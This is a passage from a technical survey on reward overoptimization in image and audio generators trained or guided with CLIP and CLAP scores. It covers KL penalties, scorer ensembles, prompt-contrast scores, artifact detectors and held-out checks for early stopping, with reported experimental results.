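Guidance and related methods don't change the generator's weights, so a penalty has to act on each image. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied noise optimization, which uses the gradient of a reward to change the random noise that the generator starts from and adds along the way. An earlier method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), tries to prevent exploits by keeping the noise statistically normal. DNO still produced a high-scoring picture without a fly when given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and an aesthetic reward.

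Zhai and colleagues argue that limits on the noise are not enough because a tiny change in the noise can change the picture completely. They prove this for a toy sampler that multiplies its value by θ at each step and adds noise with variance σ². After many steps, two starting values a distance d apart lead to final distributions with a KL divergence of about d²(θ² − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 1, the divergence is about 1.5d² for θ = 2 and 49.5d² for θ = 10, so no limit on d alone guarantees a small divergence.

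MIRA therefore penalizes the change in the distribution of images:

loss = −r(x₀) + β KL( p(x₀ | z) ‖ p(x₀ | z₀) )

where z₀ is the original noise and z is the optimized noise. This divergence is also impossible to compute exactly, and MIRA replaces it with

Σ_t σ_t² ( ‖s(x_t | z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖² )

where s is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. Unlike a true KL divergence, this difference can be negative. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values they observed to sampling error, but nothing in the formula stops an optimizer from pushing it below zero by making the second term large. They leave open how closely it follows the true divergence.

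The MIRA paper tests its method by optimizing the aesthetic score of pictures for 45 animal prompts and using CLIPScore to check whether the pictures still match their prompts.

| Method | Aesthetic score (the target) | CLIPScore (the check) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 6.04 | 24.1 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 |

One hundred people compared pictures from MIRA and DNO, and MIRA won 80.3% of the comparisons. However, MIRA raised the aesthetic score only about 8% as much as DNO did, from 5.37 for unoptimized pictures, so much of its advantage in this test may come from having changed the pictures very little. MIRA also took about five minutes per picture, while best-of-50 took under two and achieved a higher aesthetic score.

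The tests with simpler rewards are more convincing. When the reward was darkness, MIRA achieved 84% of DNO's gain, and GPT-4o chose MIRA's pictures over DNO's in 64% of comparisons. When the reward was brightness, the figures were 87% and 78%. GPT-4o was instructed to favor natural lighting and visible texture, which put the nearly black or white pictures that DNO tends to produce at a disadvantage, but those pictures had also often lost what the prompt asked for.

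Zhai and colleagues also varied β with darkness as the reward. A higher β gave darker pictures less often but raised CLIPScore, while a low β led to reward hacking. CLIPScore could be used to detect the hacking because it was not the reward. If a developer used MIRA to raise CLIP similarity, lowering β would raise the score whether or not the pictures still matched their prompts, so the developer would need a different check to choose β.

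## Ensembles of embedding models and mixed rewards

Scoring each output with several models can stop a generator from exploiting a flaw in one of them, but it doesn't help when they all share the flaw. The combined score is meant to make an exploit score lower than a good output, whereas a KL penalty limits how common the exploit can become.

### Three ways to combine scores

Encoders give similarities in different ranges, so a developer usually has to standardize each encoder's scores before combining them, by subtracting their average over ordinary outputs and dividing by their standard deviation. A score of 1 is then one standard deviation above average for any encoder.

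In a toy example, three encoders score a faithful image and an exploit. Rank 1 is the better of the two images.

| Image | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C | Mean | Minimum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.33 |
| Exploit | 4.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.67 |

The mean ranks the exploit above the faithful image because encoder A's error outweighs the other two scores. The minimum and the average rank both put the faithful image first. If the exploit scored 4.0 with all three encoders, it would win under every rule.

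With the minimum score, one encoder's error can put a faithful image below a mediocre one. If encoder B scores the faithful image too low, so that its three scores are 1.0, −0.5 and 1.1, it loses to a mediocre image that scores 0 with all three. Averaging ranks discards the size of the gaps between scores, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. Ranks also have no useful gradient, so they are suitable for best-of-N but not for guidance.

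How much an average helps depends on how closely the errors are related. Suppose each of K scorers has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has the standard deviation

σ × √( 1/K + (1 − 1/K) ρ )

If each scorer's error has standard deviation σ, averaging three scorers with uncorrelated errors reduces it to 0.58σ. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, three scorers reduce it only to 0.93σ, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.89σ. These figures apply to ordinary outputs. Optimization favors unusual outputs on which the errors agree, so the real protection is probably weaker.

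CLIP models don't share all their flaws. Ganz and Elad made drawings with ordinary CLIP and no altered copies, and other CLIP models mostly failed to recognize them. But an optimizer can also search for a picture that fools several encoders at once. Freiberger and colleagues searched for a single picture that fit many titles, and the same method should also work for raising the lowest of a picture's scores from three encoders.

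### Pairs of CLIP encoders in 3D generation

An early example of a true CLIP ensemble comes from 3D generation. Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, made 3D objects from text without any 3D training data. Each object was a grid of small cubes with a density and a colour. One optimization step works like this:

1. The program renders a picture of the object from a random direction.
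2. It makes many copies of the picture, usually 64, with different colours, positions, backgrounds and perspectives.
3. CLIP scores the copies against the prompt.
4. The gradient of the score changes the densities and colours in the grid.

Extra loss terms favored smooth, compact objects, but no trained generator restricted the search, so the optimizer had a lot of freedom to find adversarial results.

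Lee and Chang compared five CLIP image encoders. Two mid-sized vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, produced fairly coherent objects. The largest encoder, ViT-L/14, produced noisy and incoherent ones, even though the program averaged its scores over altered copies of each image. Lee and Chang suspect that adversarial images become easier to find once a model is large enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the opposite for language models, where larger proxies led to a weaker decline, but they didn't follow the proxy's gradient through the output, so the two results may not conflict.

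For the ensemble, Lee and Chang added the similarity from a second CLIP model at half weight:

loss = −cos₁ − 0.5 × cos₂ + other terms

Pairing ViT-L/14 with either of the mid-sized encoders gave coherent objects again, and some, including a bonsai and a vase of flowers, had finer detail than with any single encoder. A pizza had less detail than with one mid-sized encoder. Lee and Chang think the two encoders gave their highest scores to different pizzas, so each pushed the object toward a different one.

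The evidence for these ensembles is a handful of example pictures, without human ratings or an independent score. The mid-sized encoders also produced coherent objects on their own. The examples therefore suggest that a large encoder can add detail while another encoder keeps the object recognizable, but they don't show how often this works.

A separate test shows how much of a CLIP score can be specific to one encoder. Lee and Chang optimized objects with ViT-B/16, then measured how often each of two encoders matched an object to its prompt from among 153. They tested the earlier system Dream Fields and two versions of their own system.

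| System, optimized with ViT-B/16 | Correct, ViT-B/16 | Correct, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields | 93.5% | 59.8% |
| Grid optimized directly | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| Grid produced by a neural network | 98.7% | 88.2% |

Dream Fields had slightly higher accuracy than the directly optimized grid when judged by the encoder it was optimized against, but 23 points lower when judged by ViT-B/32. The second encoder thus detected a difference that the first missed, which is what an ensemble needs. Accuracies with ViT-B/32 are still high, so many of the outputs that scored well with one encoder also scored well with the other.

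### Comparing a prompt with altered prompts

A developer can also get several scores from a single model by changing the prompt. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* introduces TextNorm, which checks whether an image fits its prompt better than it fits similar prompts with different meanings. For "a photo of two dogs", the altered prompts might be "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". A language model writes the altered prompts, guided by examples of mistakes that image generators often make.

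For an image x, a prompt c₀ and altered prompts c₁ to c_m, the new score is

s(x, c₀) = exp( r(x, c₀)/τ ) / Σ_j exp( r(x, c_j)/τ )

where r is the original reward, τ is a temperature and the sum runs from j = 0 to m. This is the same softmax that CLIP uses in training to pick the right text for an image.

In a toy example, the reward is CLIP similarity and τ is 0.01. A faithful picture has a similarity of 0.30 with its prompt and 0.25 and 0.24 with two altered prompts, so its new score is 0.99. An adversarial picture has similarities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39 with the same prompts. Its similarity to the original prompt is higher, but its new score is only 0.42 because CLIP overrates it for all three prompts.

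Judging from the formula, this protection seems to have gaps. A picture with the words "two dogs" written on it may well fit "two dogs" better than "three dogs", so TextNorm could still reward the lettering. A fault that affects the picture's fit with every prompt equally, such as a distorted leg, also doesn't change the score.

The researchers tested TextNorm on 27,500 images for 550 prompts, with three people judging whether each image matched its prompt. They measured AUROC, the chance that a reward scores a matching image higher than a mismatched one. Random guessing gets 0.5, and plain CLIP similarity got between 0.60 and 0.72 on the three groups of prompts. PickScore did better, and the researchers used it as the starting point for comparing the method's parts.

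| Reward | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore with random altered prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore with altered prompts from a language model | 0.780 |
| The same, combined with ImageReward | 0.822 |

Random prompts made the score worse, so the method depends on well-chosen alternatives. Combining PickScore with ImageReward helped more than the altered prompts did. The researchers didn't report results for the two rewards combined without altered prompts, so the ensemble might account for even more of the gain. They also tuned the method's settings lightly on the same benchmark, which may have slightly inflated the results.

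For some prompts they averaged the two normalized scores. For the others they also subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ × variance

With λ = 1, the exploit in the earlier toy example would fall from a mean of 1.3 to −2.36, while the faithful image would stay at 0.99. Like the minimum, this rule penalizes a good image that one model fails to recognize.

They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the combined score and asked people to compare its images with those from the original generator and from versions tuned on ImageReward or PickScore alone. When they fine-tuned on the highest-scoring images from the original generator, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons as the alternatives on matching the prompt, with similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, its advantage in matching the prompt grew, but image quality got worse. They suspect this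 happened because the people whose judgements they used to tune TextNorm had paid more attention to the match than to quality.

The reward used in each training run also determined when that run stopped. TextNorm's advantage could therefore come partly from a better stopping point, not only from a better training signal.

### Mixing CLIP with other kinds of scorer

Most tests of combined scores mix CLIP similarity with scores that measure something else. Ma and colleagues ranked the images for each prompt by CLIPScore, by an aesthetic score and by ImageReward, then kept the image with the best average rank. They used ranks because the three scores have very different scales. The table compares this method with the CLIPScore selection described earlier. Both used the same random search with FLUX.1-dev, and neither used the language model in the search.

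| Images selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting by average rank raised CLIPScore about half as much as selecting on CLIPScore did, but it raised the language model's rating twice as much. It also avoided the trade-off in which selecting on either CLIPScore or the aesthetic score lowered the other. The language model rated accuracy, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional effect, so it favored images that did well in several respects.

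The ensemble did less well when only the picture's content mattered. Ma and colleagues repeated the search on prompts that specify the colours, positions and numbers of objects, this time with about 64 images per prompt. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, ran a similar test with the generator Infinity-2B, selecting one image from 195. They also tried a version of LLaVA-OneVision (a language model that takes images as input) trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

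| Images selected by | FLUX, colour | FLUX, position | FLUX, number | Infinity, colour | Infinity, position | Infinity, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average rank | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
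| LLaVA-OneVision | – | – | – | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

The average rank matched or beat CLIPScore in every column. But with FLUX, ImageReward alone did better than the ensemble that contained it. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic score, which makes up a third of the ensemble but doesn't measure whether a picture shows the right colours or positions.

ImageReward's lead on colour is less certain than it looks because ImageReward is built on BLIP and the benchmark scores colours with a version of BLIP, so the two may make the same mistakes. The benchmark scores positions with an object detector, and LLaVA-OneVision improved those scores most clearly. With Infinity, CLIPScore didn't improve positions at all, and the ensemble only raised the score from 0.26 to 0.29. When most of the scorers judge a property poorly, replacing them with one that can judge it may help more than averaging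 them.

A better scorer takes more compute. Riise and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds per image for CLIPScore and 500 for LLaVA-OneVision. The three scorers in the ensemble would take 58 milliseconds if run one after another. LLaVA-OneVision also often rated several images equally, so Riise and colleagues used ImageReward to break ties in further tests. This combination lets ImageReward choose only among tied images, so a high ImageReward score can't make up for a mismatch that LLaVA-OneVision has detected.

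Adding more scorers gives a similar compromise. In *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) combined the ranks from eight scorers, including CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2. The ensemble usually came second on each measure, behind direct optimization of that measure, and had the best average rank. This is partly true by construction, because the ensemble included many of those measures. They also report that a search with enough compute can exploit weaknesses in its scorers.

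The scorers in an ensemble can be less independent than they seem. The aesthetic score that Ma and colleagues used is a small network on top of CLIP's image embedding, and PickScore and HPSv2 are further-trained versions of CLIP. An image that exploits errors in CLIP's image encoder could therefore get wrong scores from several members of such an ensemble at once. None of these experiments tested for this, since they selected images from ordinary generators, which rarely produce adversarial ones.

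### One scorer for the gradient and another for the choice

Instead of averaging two scorers, a developer can use one to guide the generator and the other to choose among the results. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, call this a double verifier. They tested it on a diffusion model that takes no prompt, which they steered toward images of a given class:

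1. The sampler follows the gradient of one image classifier to make several candidates.
2. A second classifier scores the finished candidates, and the program keeps the best.
3. A third classifier, which played no part in the search, judges whether the image shows the right class.

| Candidates per image | Correct, one classifier for both jobs | Correct, separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% |
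| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% |

Using separate classifiers helped more as the number of candidates grew. Separate classifiers with four candidates did slightly better than a single classifier with eight. At eight candidates, their images were also more like real photographs, with an FID of 127.8 compared with 155.7 for the single classifier.

This makes sense if some candidates are adversarial. Guidance has already raised every candidate's score with the first classifier, whether or not the image shows the right class. Choosing by the same score then favors the candidates that best exploit that classifier, while scoring with a different classifier can filter them out. In the toy example at the start of this section, guidance with encoder A could produce the exploit, but encoder B would score it 0.1 and the faithful image 0.9, so selecting by B's score would pick the faithful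 image.

The results are averages over only two classes, and the scorers were ordinary classifiers, not CLIP models. The two classifiers used in the search also took input images of different sizes, 224 and 384 pixels across, so part of the improvement could come from one classifier scoring images better, not only from the two being different.

The same arrangement should work for CLIP guidance, especially with encoders trained on different data. The scorer that chooses doesn't need a gradient, so it could be a slow language model or even a person. The separation is harder to maintain in training. If a developer uses the second scorer to pick winners for DPO over many rounds, the generator also learns to produce what that scorer rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake.

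### Artifacts that several rewards miss

Training optimizes a mixture of rewards harder than selection does, and two rewards can both fail to penalize the same fault. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro using HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, both together, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier and more moderate improvements than either reward alone, but the images were still oversaturated.

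Structural artifacts appeared in all four cases, including bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head. None of the four used plain CLIP similarity as the reward, though HPS is built on CLIP.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with artifacts. They counted how often each score was higher for the clean picture.

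| Score | Preferred the clean picture | Tie | Preferred the picture with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

When Grounding DINO scored two pictures differently, it usually ranked them correctly, but it gave equal scores to 143 pairs. HPS ranked barely more than half of all pairs correctly, so adding it would settle many of those ties almost at random. This explains why combining the two rewards did not remove the artifacts.

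ArtifactReward, in the last row, is a score that Hong and colleagues built for this purpose. They ask the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They used a program to improve the wording of the question with about 200 labelled pictures, without retraining the model. The program collected the pictures the model misjudged, used a language model to explain the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best separated clean pictures from flawed ones.

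They then added ArtifactReward to the training mixtures. GPT-4o judged pictures from the larger version of Janus-Pro, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
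| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Four-reward mixture | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Four-reward mixture + ArtifactReward | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With HPS alone, the pictures became more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. Adding Grounding DINO turned both losses into gains. The four-reward mixture, taken from the earlier system T2I-R1, combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images. Its pictures were less realistic than those from the pair of HPS and ArtifactReward. The results here depended more on what the added scorers could detect than on how many there were.

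ArtifactReward lowered aesthetic quality in all three comparisons, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. The damage from training on HPS alone also depended on the generator. The smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, improved on all three measures.

ArtifactReward still gave the flawed picture the higher score in 39 of the 202 pairs. A generator trained on ArtifactReward for long enough could learn to make the artifacts the reward misses. The developers would then have to label new pictures and improve the question again.

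### Combining scores for audio

The same reasoning applies to CLAP. Gu and colleagues avoided the damage from training on CLAP similarity alone by adding two measures of how close the generated audio was to real recordings. These measures detected something that CLAP similarity did not.

An ensemble of CLAP models probably wouldn't stop a generator from overlapping sounds that the prompt asks for in sequence. The four CLAP-type models that Cheng and Lerch tested did little better than guessing at the order of two instruments, so their average score would still contain very little information about order. Taking the minimum wouldn't help either, because a clip with a dog barking and a siren sounding throughout could score high with all four.

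Adding a sound-quality score would not detect the overlap if the overlapping sounds are clean. Checking start times would not detect it either, so the mixed reward would need a score for how much the events overlap. That score should apply only when the prompt describes a sequence, since a prompt such as "a dog barks while a siren passes" calls for overlap.

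## Held-out measurements and early stopping

A rising combined score can't show when to stop training, however the developer combines the scores, because the generator is trained to raise it. Early stopping requires a held-out measure of quality or match, meaning one that wasn't used in the optimization. The developer saves the generator at several points during training, applies the held-out measure to each saved version and keeps the best one.

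Scoring new prompts with the training reward doesn't make the measure held-out. In *AutoSynth*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2026) computed their training reward on 64 validation clips every 1,000 updates. This check can detect a collapsed run or a model that works only on its training examples, but it can't detect an exploit, because a sound that CLAP overrates gets a high score on new clips too.

CLAP similarity also correlates weakly with listeners' ratings. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,405 pairs of sounds and descriptions, and found a rank correlation of 0.280 for LAION-CLAP and 0.278 for Microsoft's CLAP. Among pairs rated above 5 out of 10, where a good generator's clips should be, the correlation for LAION-CLAP was 0.162. Part of that drop is expected, since narrowing the range of ratings lowers the correlation for almost any score. *AQAScore*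 (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) reports 0.35 to 0.43 for several other CLAP checkpoints on the same collection of ratings, so the correlation depends on the checkpoint and perhaps on which ratings are included.

### Another CLIP or CLAP model

The least independent check is another checkpoint of the same model, like the second LAION-CLAP checkpoint that TangoFlux's developers used for evaluation. It reveals only exploits that depend on one particular set of weights. Fine-tuning a checkpoint on human ratings makes it more useful but not much more independent. Takano and colleagues raised LAION-CLAP's correlation with listeners' ratings from 0.280 to 0.457 by fine-tuning it on 1,925 rated pairs. The fine-tuned model probably still shares some of the flaws that a generator trained on LAION-CLAP would exploit, because it started from LAION-CLAP's weights.

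An early comparison of two guidance methods shows how a second CLIP model can fail as a check. In 2021, Nichol and colleagues guided the diffusion model GLIDE either with CLIP's gradient or with classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use CLIP. In classifier-free guidance, the generator predicts the noise in a picture twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

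The guidance scale s is 1 for ordinary sampling, and a higher value makes the prompt count for more.

CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was producing adversarial examples for the scoring CLIP model, so they had people make 1,000 comparisons of how well pictures matched the caption and another 1,000 of how realistic they looked. They then converted the results to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

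| Guidance | Elo, match to caption | Elo, realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free | 110.9 | 82.7 |

A method rated d points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Classifier-free guidance should therefore beat CLIP guidance about 62% of the time on the match and 71% on realism. CLIP guidance still beat no guidance on the match, about 69% of the time, so its higher scores partly reflected a real improvement. Human raters had picked the best guidance scale for each method in an earlier round, so these figures show CLIP guidance near its best.

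The human ratings confirm that the CLIP score ranked the two methods wrongly, but they don't prove that adversarial examples were the reason. CLIP guidance might also have produced odd-looking pictures that CLIP correctly scored as on topic, and people may rate the match lower when a picture looks bad.

The guiding model and the scoring model were different networks. The guide was a large CLIP that Nichol and colleagues trained on noisy pictures, with half of the data from the original CLIP's dataset. The scorer was a smaller CLIP released by OpenAI. In Ganz and Elad's drawing experiment, by contrast, other CLIP models did expose the problem. A second CLIP can therefore detect a texture that inflates only one encoder's score, but it may miss a bias that several encoders share.

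### Another embedding family

Like CLAP, LanguageBind embeds sounds and texts in a shared space, but it comes from a different research project. Wu and colleagues used it to check AutoSynth, a model that takes a sound and generates a program for the synthesizer Helm that recreates it. The program contains notes, 133 parameter settings and connections between controls. When the input is text, the audio generator Stable Audio 3 first turns it into a sound for AutoSynth to recreate.

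AutoSynth was trained on examples and then with a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward had eight parts. One was CLAP distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so lower is better. Others compared the output's pitch, loudness and frequency content with the target sound's, and two came from AudioBox, a model that predicts how listeners rate a sound. The reward did not include LanguageBind distance or AudioBox's production-quality score.

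| Task | CLAP distance | LanguageBind distance | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating real recordings | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.746 → 0.649 | – |
| Text prompts about sound design | 0.601 → 0.550 | 0.671 → 0.638 | 7.28 → 7.43 |
| Text descriptions of real recordings | 0.768 → 0.771 | 0.776 → 0.793 | 6.97 → 7.07 |

In the first two rows, LanguageBind distance improved along with CLAP distance, so the improvement probably didn't come only from exploiting CLAP. LanguageBind distance also improved from 0.535 to 0.397 when AutoSynth recreated sounds from another generator. But CLAP was only one part of the reward, so these results don't show what training on CLAP alone would have done.

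In the last row, both distances got worse while the production quality score rose. Wu and colleagues note that many of these descriptions name environmental sounds that the synthesizer can't produce. The two AudioBox scores in the reward, for enjoyment and usefulness, improved on the same prompts, so AutoSynth may have learned to make more pleasant sounds at the expense of matching the descriptions. A developer whose only held-out measure was production quality would have missed the worsening distances.

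Another of their experiments shows even more clearly that production quality doesn't measure how well a sound matches its target. When they added noise to sounds from another audio generator and had AutoSynth recreate them, production quality rose from 5.07 to 7.40, but the sounds became less like the clean originals, with CLAP distance growing from 0.306 to 0.451.

CLAP and LanguageBind also ranked AutoSynth and CTAG differently on the sound-design prompts. CTAG, which searches synthesizer settings for a high CLAP score, had a better CLAP distance than AutoSynth (0.519 against 0.550) but a slightly worse LanguageBind distance (0.645 against 0.638). CTAG had searched with LAION-CLAP, while the evaluation used Microsoft's CLAP, so its advantage carried over to a second CLAP but not to LanguageBind. Like LanguageBind, ten sound professionals rated AutoSynth's sounds as the better match to these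 prompts. For descriptions of real recordings, CTAG led clearly on both distances, but the listeners rated the two systems' sounds as matching equally well. A second embedding family is a better check than a second CLAP, but it can still disagree with listeners.

### Asking a language model

An audio-language model can check a clip against its prompt without computing a similarity. AQAScore gives such a model the question "Does this audio contain the sound events described by the text", followed by the prompt. It then converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score, using the formula that Li and colleagues used as a reward for Resonate.

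Kuan and colleagues compared AQAScore with human judgements. They used two collections of rated clips, RELATE and PAM, and two tests with pairs of clips, in which the scorer had to pick the clip that people thought matched the text better.

| Scorer | Rank correlation, RELATE | Rank correlation, PAM | Correct, RELATE pairs | Correct, prompts with three events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 0.556 | 0.589 | 77.6% | 67.8% |
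| Best CLAP checkpoint on each test | 0.432 | 0.477 | 76.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B), asked for a rating or a choice | 0.397 | 0.395 | 61.0% | 54.3% |

AQAScore agrees with listeners better than CLAP does, but it leads by only 1.6 percentage points on the RELATE pairs. Those pairs were also fairly easy, since the two clips' ratings differed by more than two points out of ten. The ratings of two checkpoints from one training run will often differ by less than that.

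The last row uses the same language model as the first and does much worse, so the advantage comes largely from reading the probabilities instead of the written answer. The choice of model also matters, since the base version of Audio Flamingo 3 had a correlation of 0.508 on RELATE and the version tuned for conversation had 0.389. Kuan and colleagues suspect that this tuning distorts the probabilities. Rewording the question made little difference.

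AQAScore's clearest advantage is in judging the order of events. One test uses pairs of clips that contain the same sounds in a different order, with a caption for each clip. AQAScore picked the right clip for both captions in 52% of cases, compared with 9% for the best ordinary CLAP checkpoint and about 25% for guessing. Choosing a clip for a caption is harder than choosing a caption for a clip, and it is the task that matters for a generator, because the prompt is fixed and the sound varies. AQAScore still failed in 48% of cases, so it would not reliably detect whether a generator has begun to play a dog and a siren at once. Kuan and colleagues also report that AQAScore doesn't consistently beat existing methods on two tests of choosing captions.

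They suggest using AQAScore as a reward. This could improve training, but the developer would then need a different held-out measure, such as the newer model that Li and colleagues used to evaluate Resonate.

### Human raters

People are the most independent judges, because they share neither weights nor training data with the reward. The main obstacle is time. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of pictures in about four hours. With the same effort, a developer could compare each of four checkpoints with the original generator 800 times. The standard error of each win rate would be at most 1.8 percentage points, small enough to detect a moderate decline.

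In that experiment, the generator trained for 50 rounds with the researcher's choices as the reward. A fair evaluation afterwards would need other people, because the person who supplies the reward may overlook the same flaws again when evaluating the results.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains an audio generator on CLAP similarity and saves it at five points during training. Listeners judge whether clips from each saved version match their prompts, and the held-out match is the share of clips that do. The developer also has a second CLAP checkpoint and a measure of how often events occur in the right order. All the numbers in this example are invented.

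| Training step | CLAP similarity (reward) | Held-out match | Second CLAP checkpoint | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 800 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The version from step 200 has the highest held-out match. The reward is highest at step 800, when fewer clips match than before training. The developer has to train to at least step 400 to learn that step 200 was better, so early stopping usually means going back to a saved version. Saving more often would not help much here, because a parabola through the three middle points peaks at about step 230, with a match of 0.692.

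Noise can easily change which checkpoint is chosen. If listeners judge n clips and a share p of them match, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 clips per checkpoint, the standard error at step 200 is about 0.046, larger than the true lead of 0.03 over step 100. Step 100 would then look better about a third of the time, compared with about 8% of the time with 1,000 clips. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the noise further, because some prompts are harder than others.

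Picking the highest of several noisy results also makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. If five checkpoints were equally good and each had a standard error of 0.046, the highest result would on average be about 0.05 above the true value. The developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its results on another.

The choice of measure matters at least as much. Developers using the second CLAP checkpoint would select step 400, because the generator has learned some exploits that work on both checkpoints. Those using the measure of order would select step 100. A developer who cares about both the match and the order has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and extra data won't settle that.

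### Where developers stop

Published training runs often use simpler rules. TangoFlux's developers stopped training when performance levelled off. In their comparisons, Wu and colleagues used an earlier synthesizer model, DDSynth-RL, in the version with the highest validation reward, which included CLAP. This rule would select step 800 in the example above.

Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained the language model GPT-2 to rewrite users' prompts so that Stable Diffusion would make more attractive pictures. They used a different stopping rule for each of the two training phases. In the first phase, they trained GPT-2 to imitate prompts written by people and used validation loss to stop slightly early, to leave room for exploration in the second phase. In the second phase, they ran reinforcement learning for 12,000 episodes and kept the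 final version without comparing it with earlier ones, relying on a KL penalty and a reward cap to limit overoptimization.

When a developer edits a single picture by gradient ascent, early stopping means choosing the number of steps. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues plotted, three scores that were not part of the reward got worse as the edit progressed, so a picture saved partway through might have been better than the final one.

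McAllister and colleagues saved checkpoints and applied held-out measures to them afterwards. They compared Flow-GRPO with their own training method, which works like this:

1. The generator makes two pictures from the same starting noise, with small random differences along the way.
2. The reward scores both pictures.
3. The program multiplies the difference between the pictures, Δx, by the difference between their rewards, ΔR. The result points from the lower-scoring picture toward the higher-scoring one.
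4. Training bends the generator's velocity in this direction at every sampling step.

Flow-GRPO instead pushes each step toward or away from the random noise the sampler added at that step. According to McAllister and colleagues, close to half of those individual updates may work against the reward, and most of the remaining change is unrelated to it.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty for up to 1,000 epochs. The three rewards were PickScore, the probability that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL would answer "yes" when asked whether the picture matched the caption, and a combination of the two. With the combined reward, they measured how well the pictures matched the prompt on OneIG-Bench, a separate benchmark.

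| Training method | OneIG-Bench match, epoch 200 | Highest match during training |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| Finite differences | 82.1 | 84.3 |

Flow-GRPO would have lost 8.5 points by stopping at epoch 200, and the new method only about 2. A stopping point that worked for one method is therefore a poor guide to when to stop another, even with the same generator and reward.

Diversity fell under all three rewards, fastest with PickScore and slowest with Qwen2.5-VL. At equal reward, the two training methods reduced diversity by about the same amount. Diversity was highest before training, so choosing the most diverse checkpoint would mean not training at all. The developer instead has to decide in advance how much diversity to give up.

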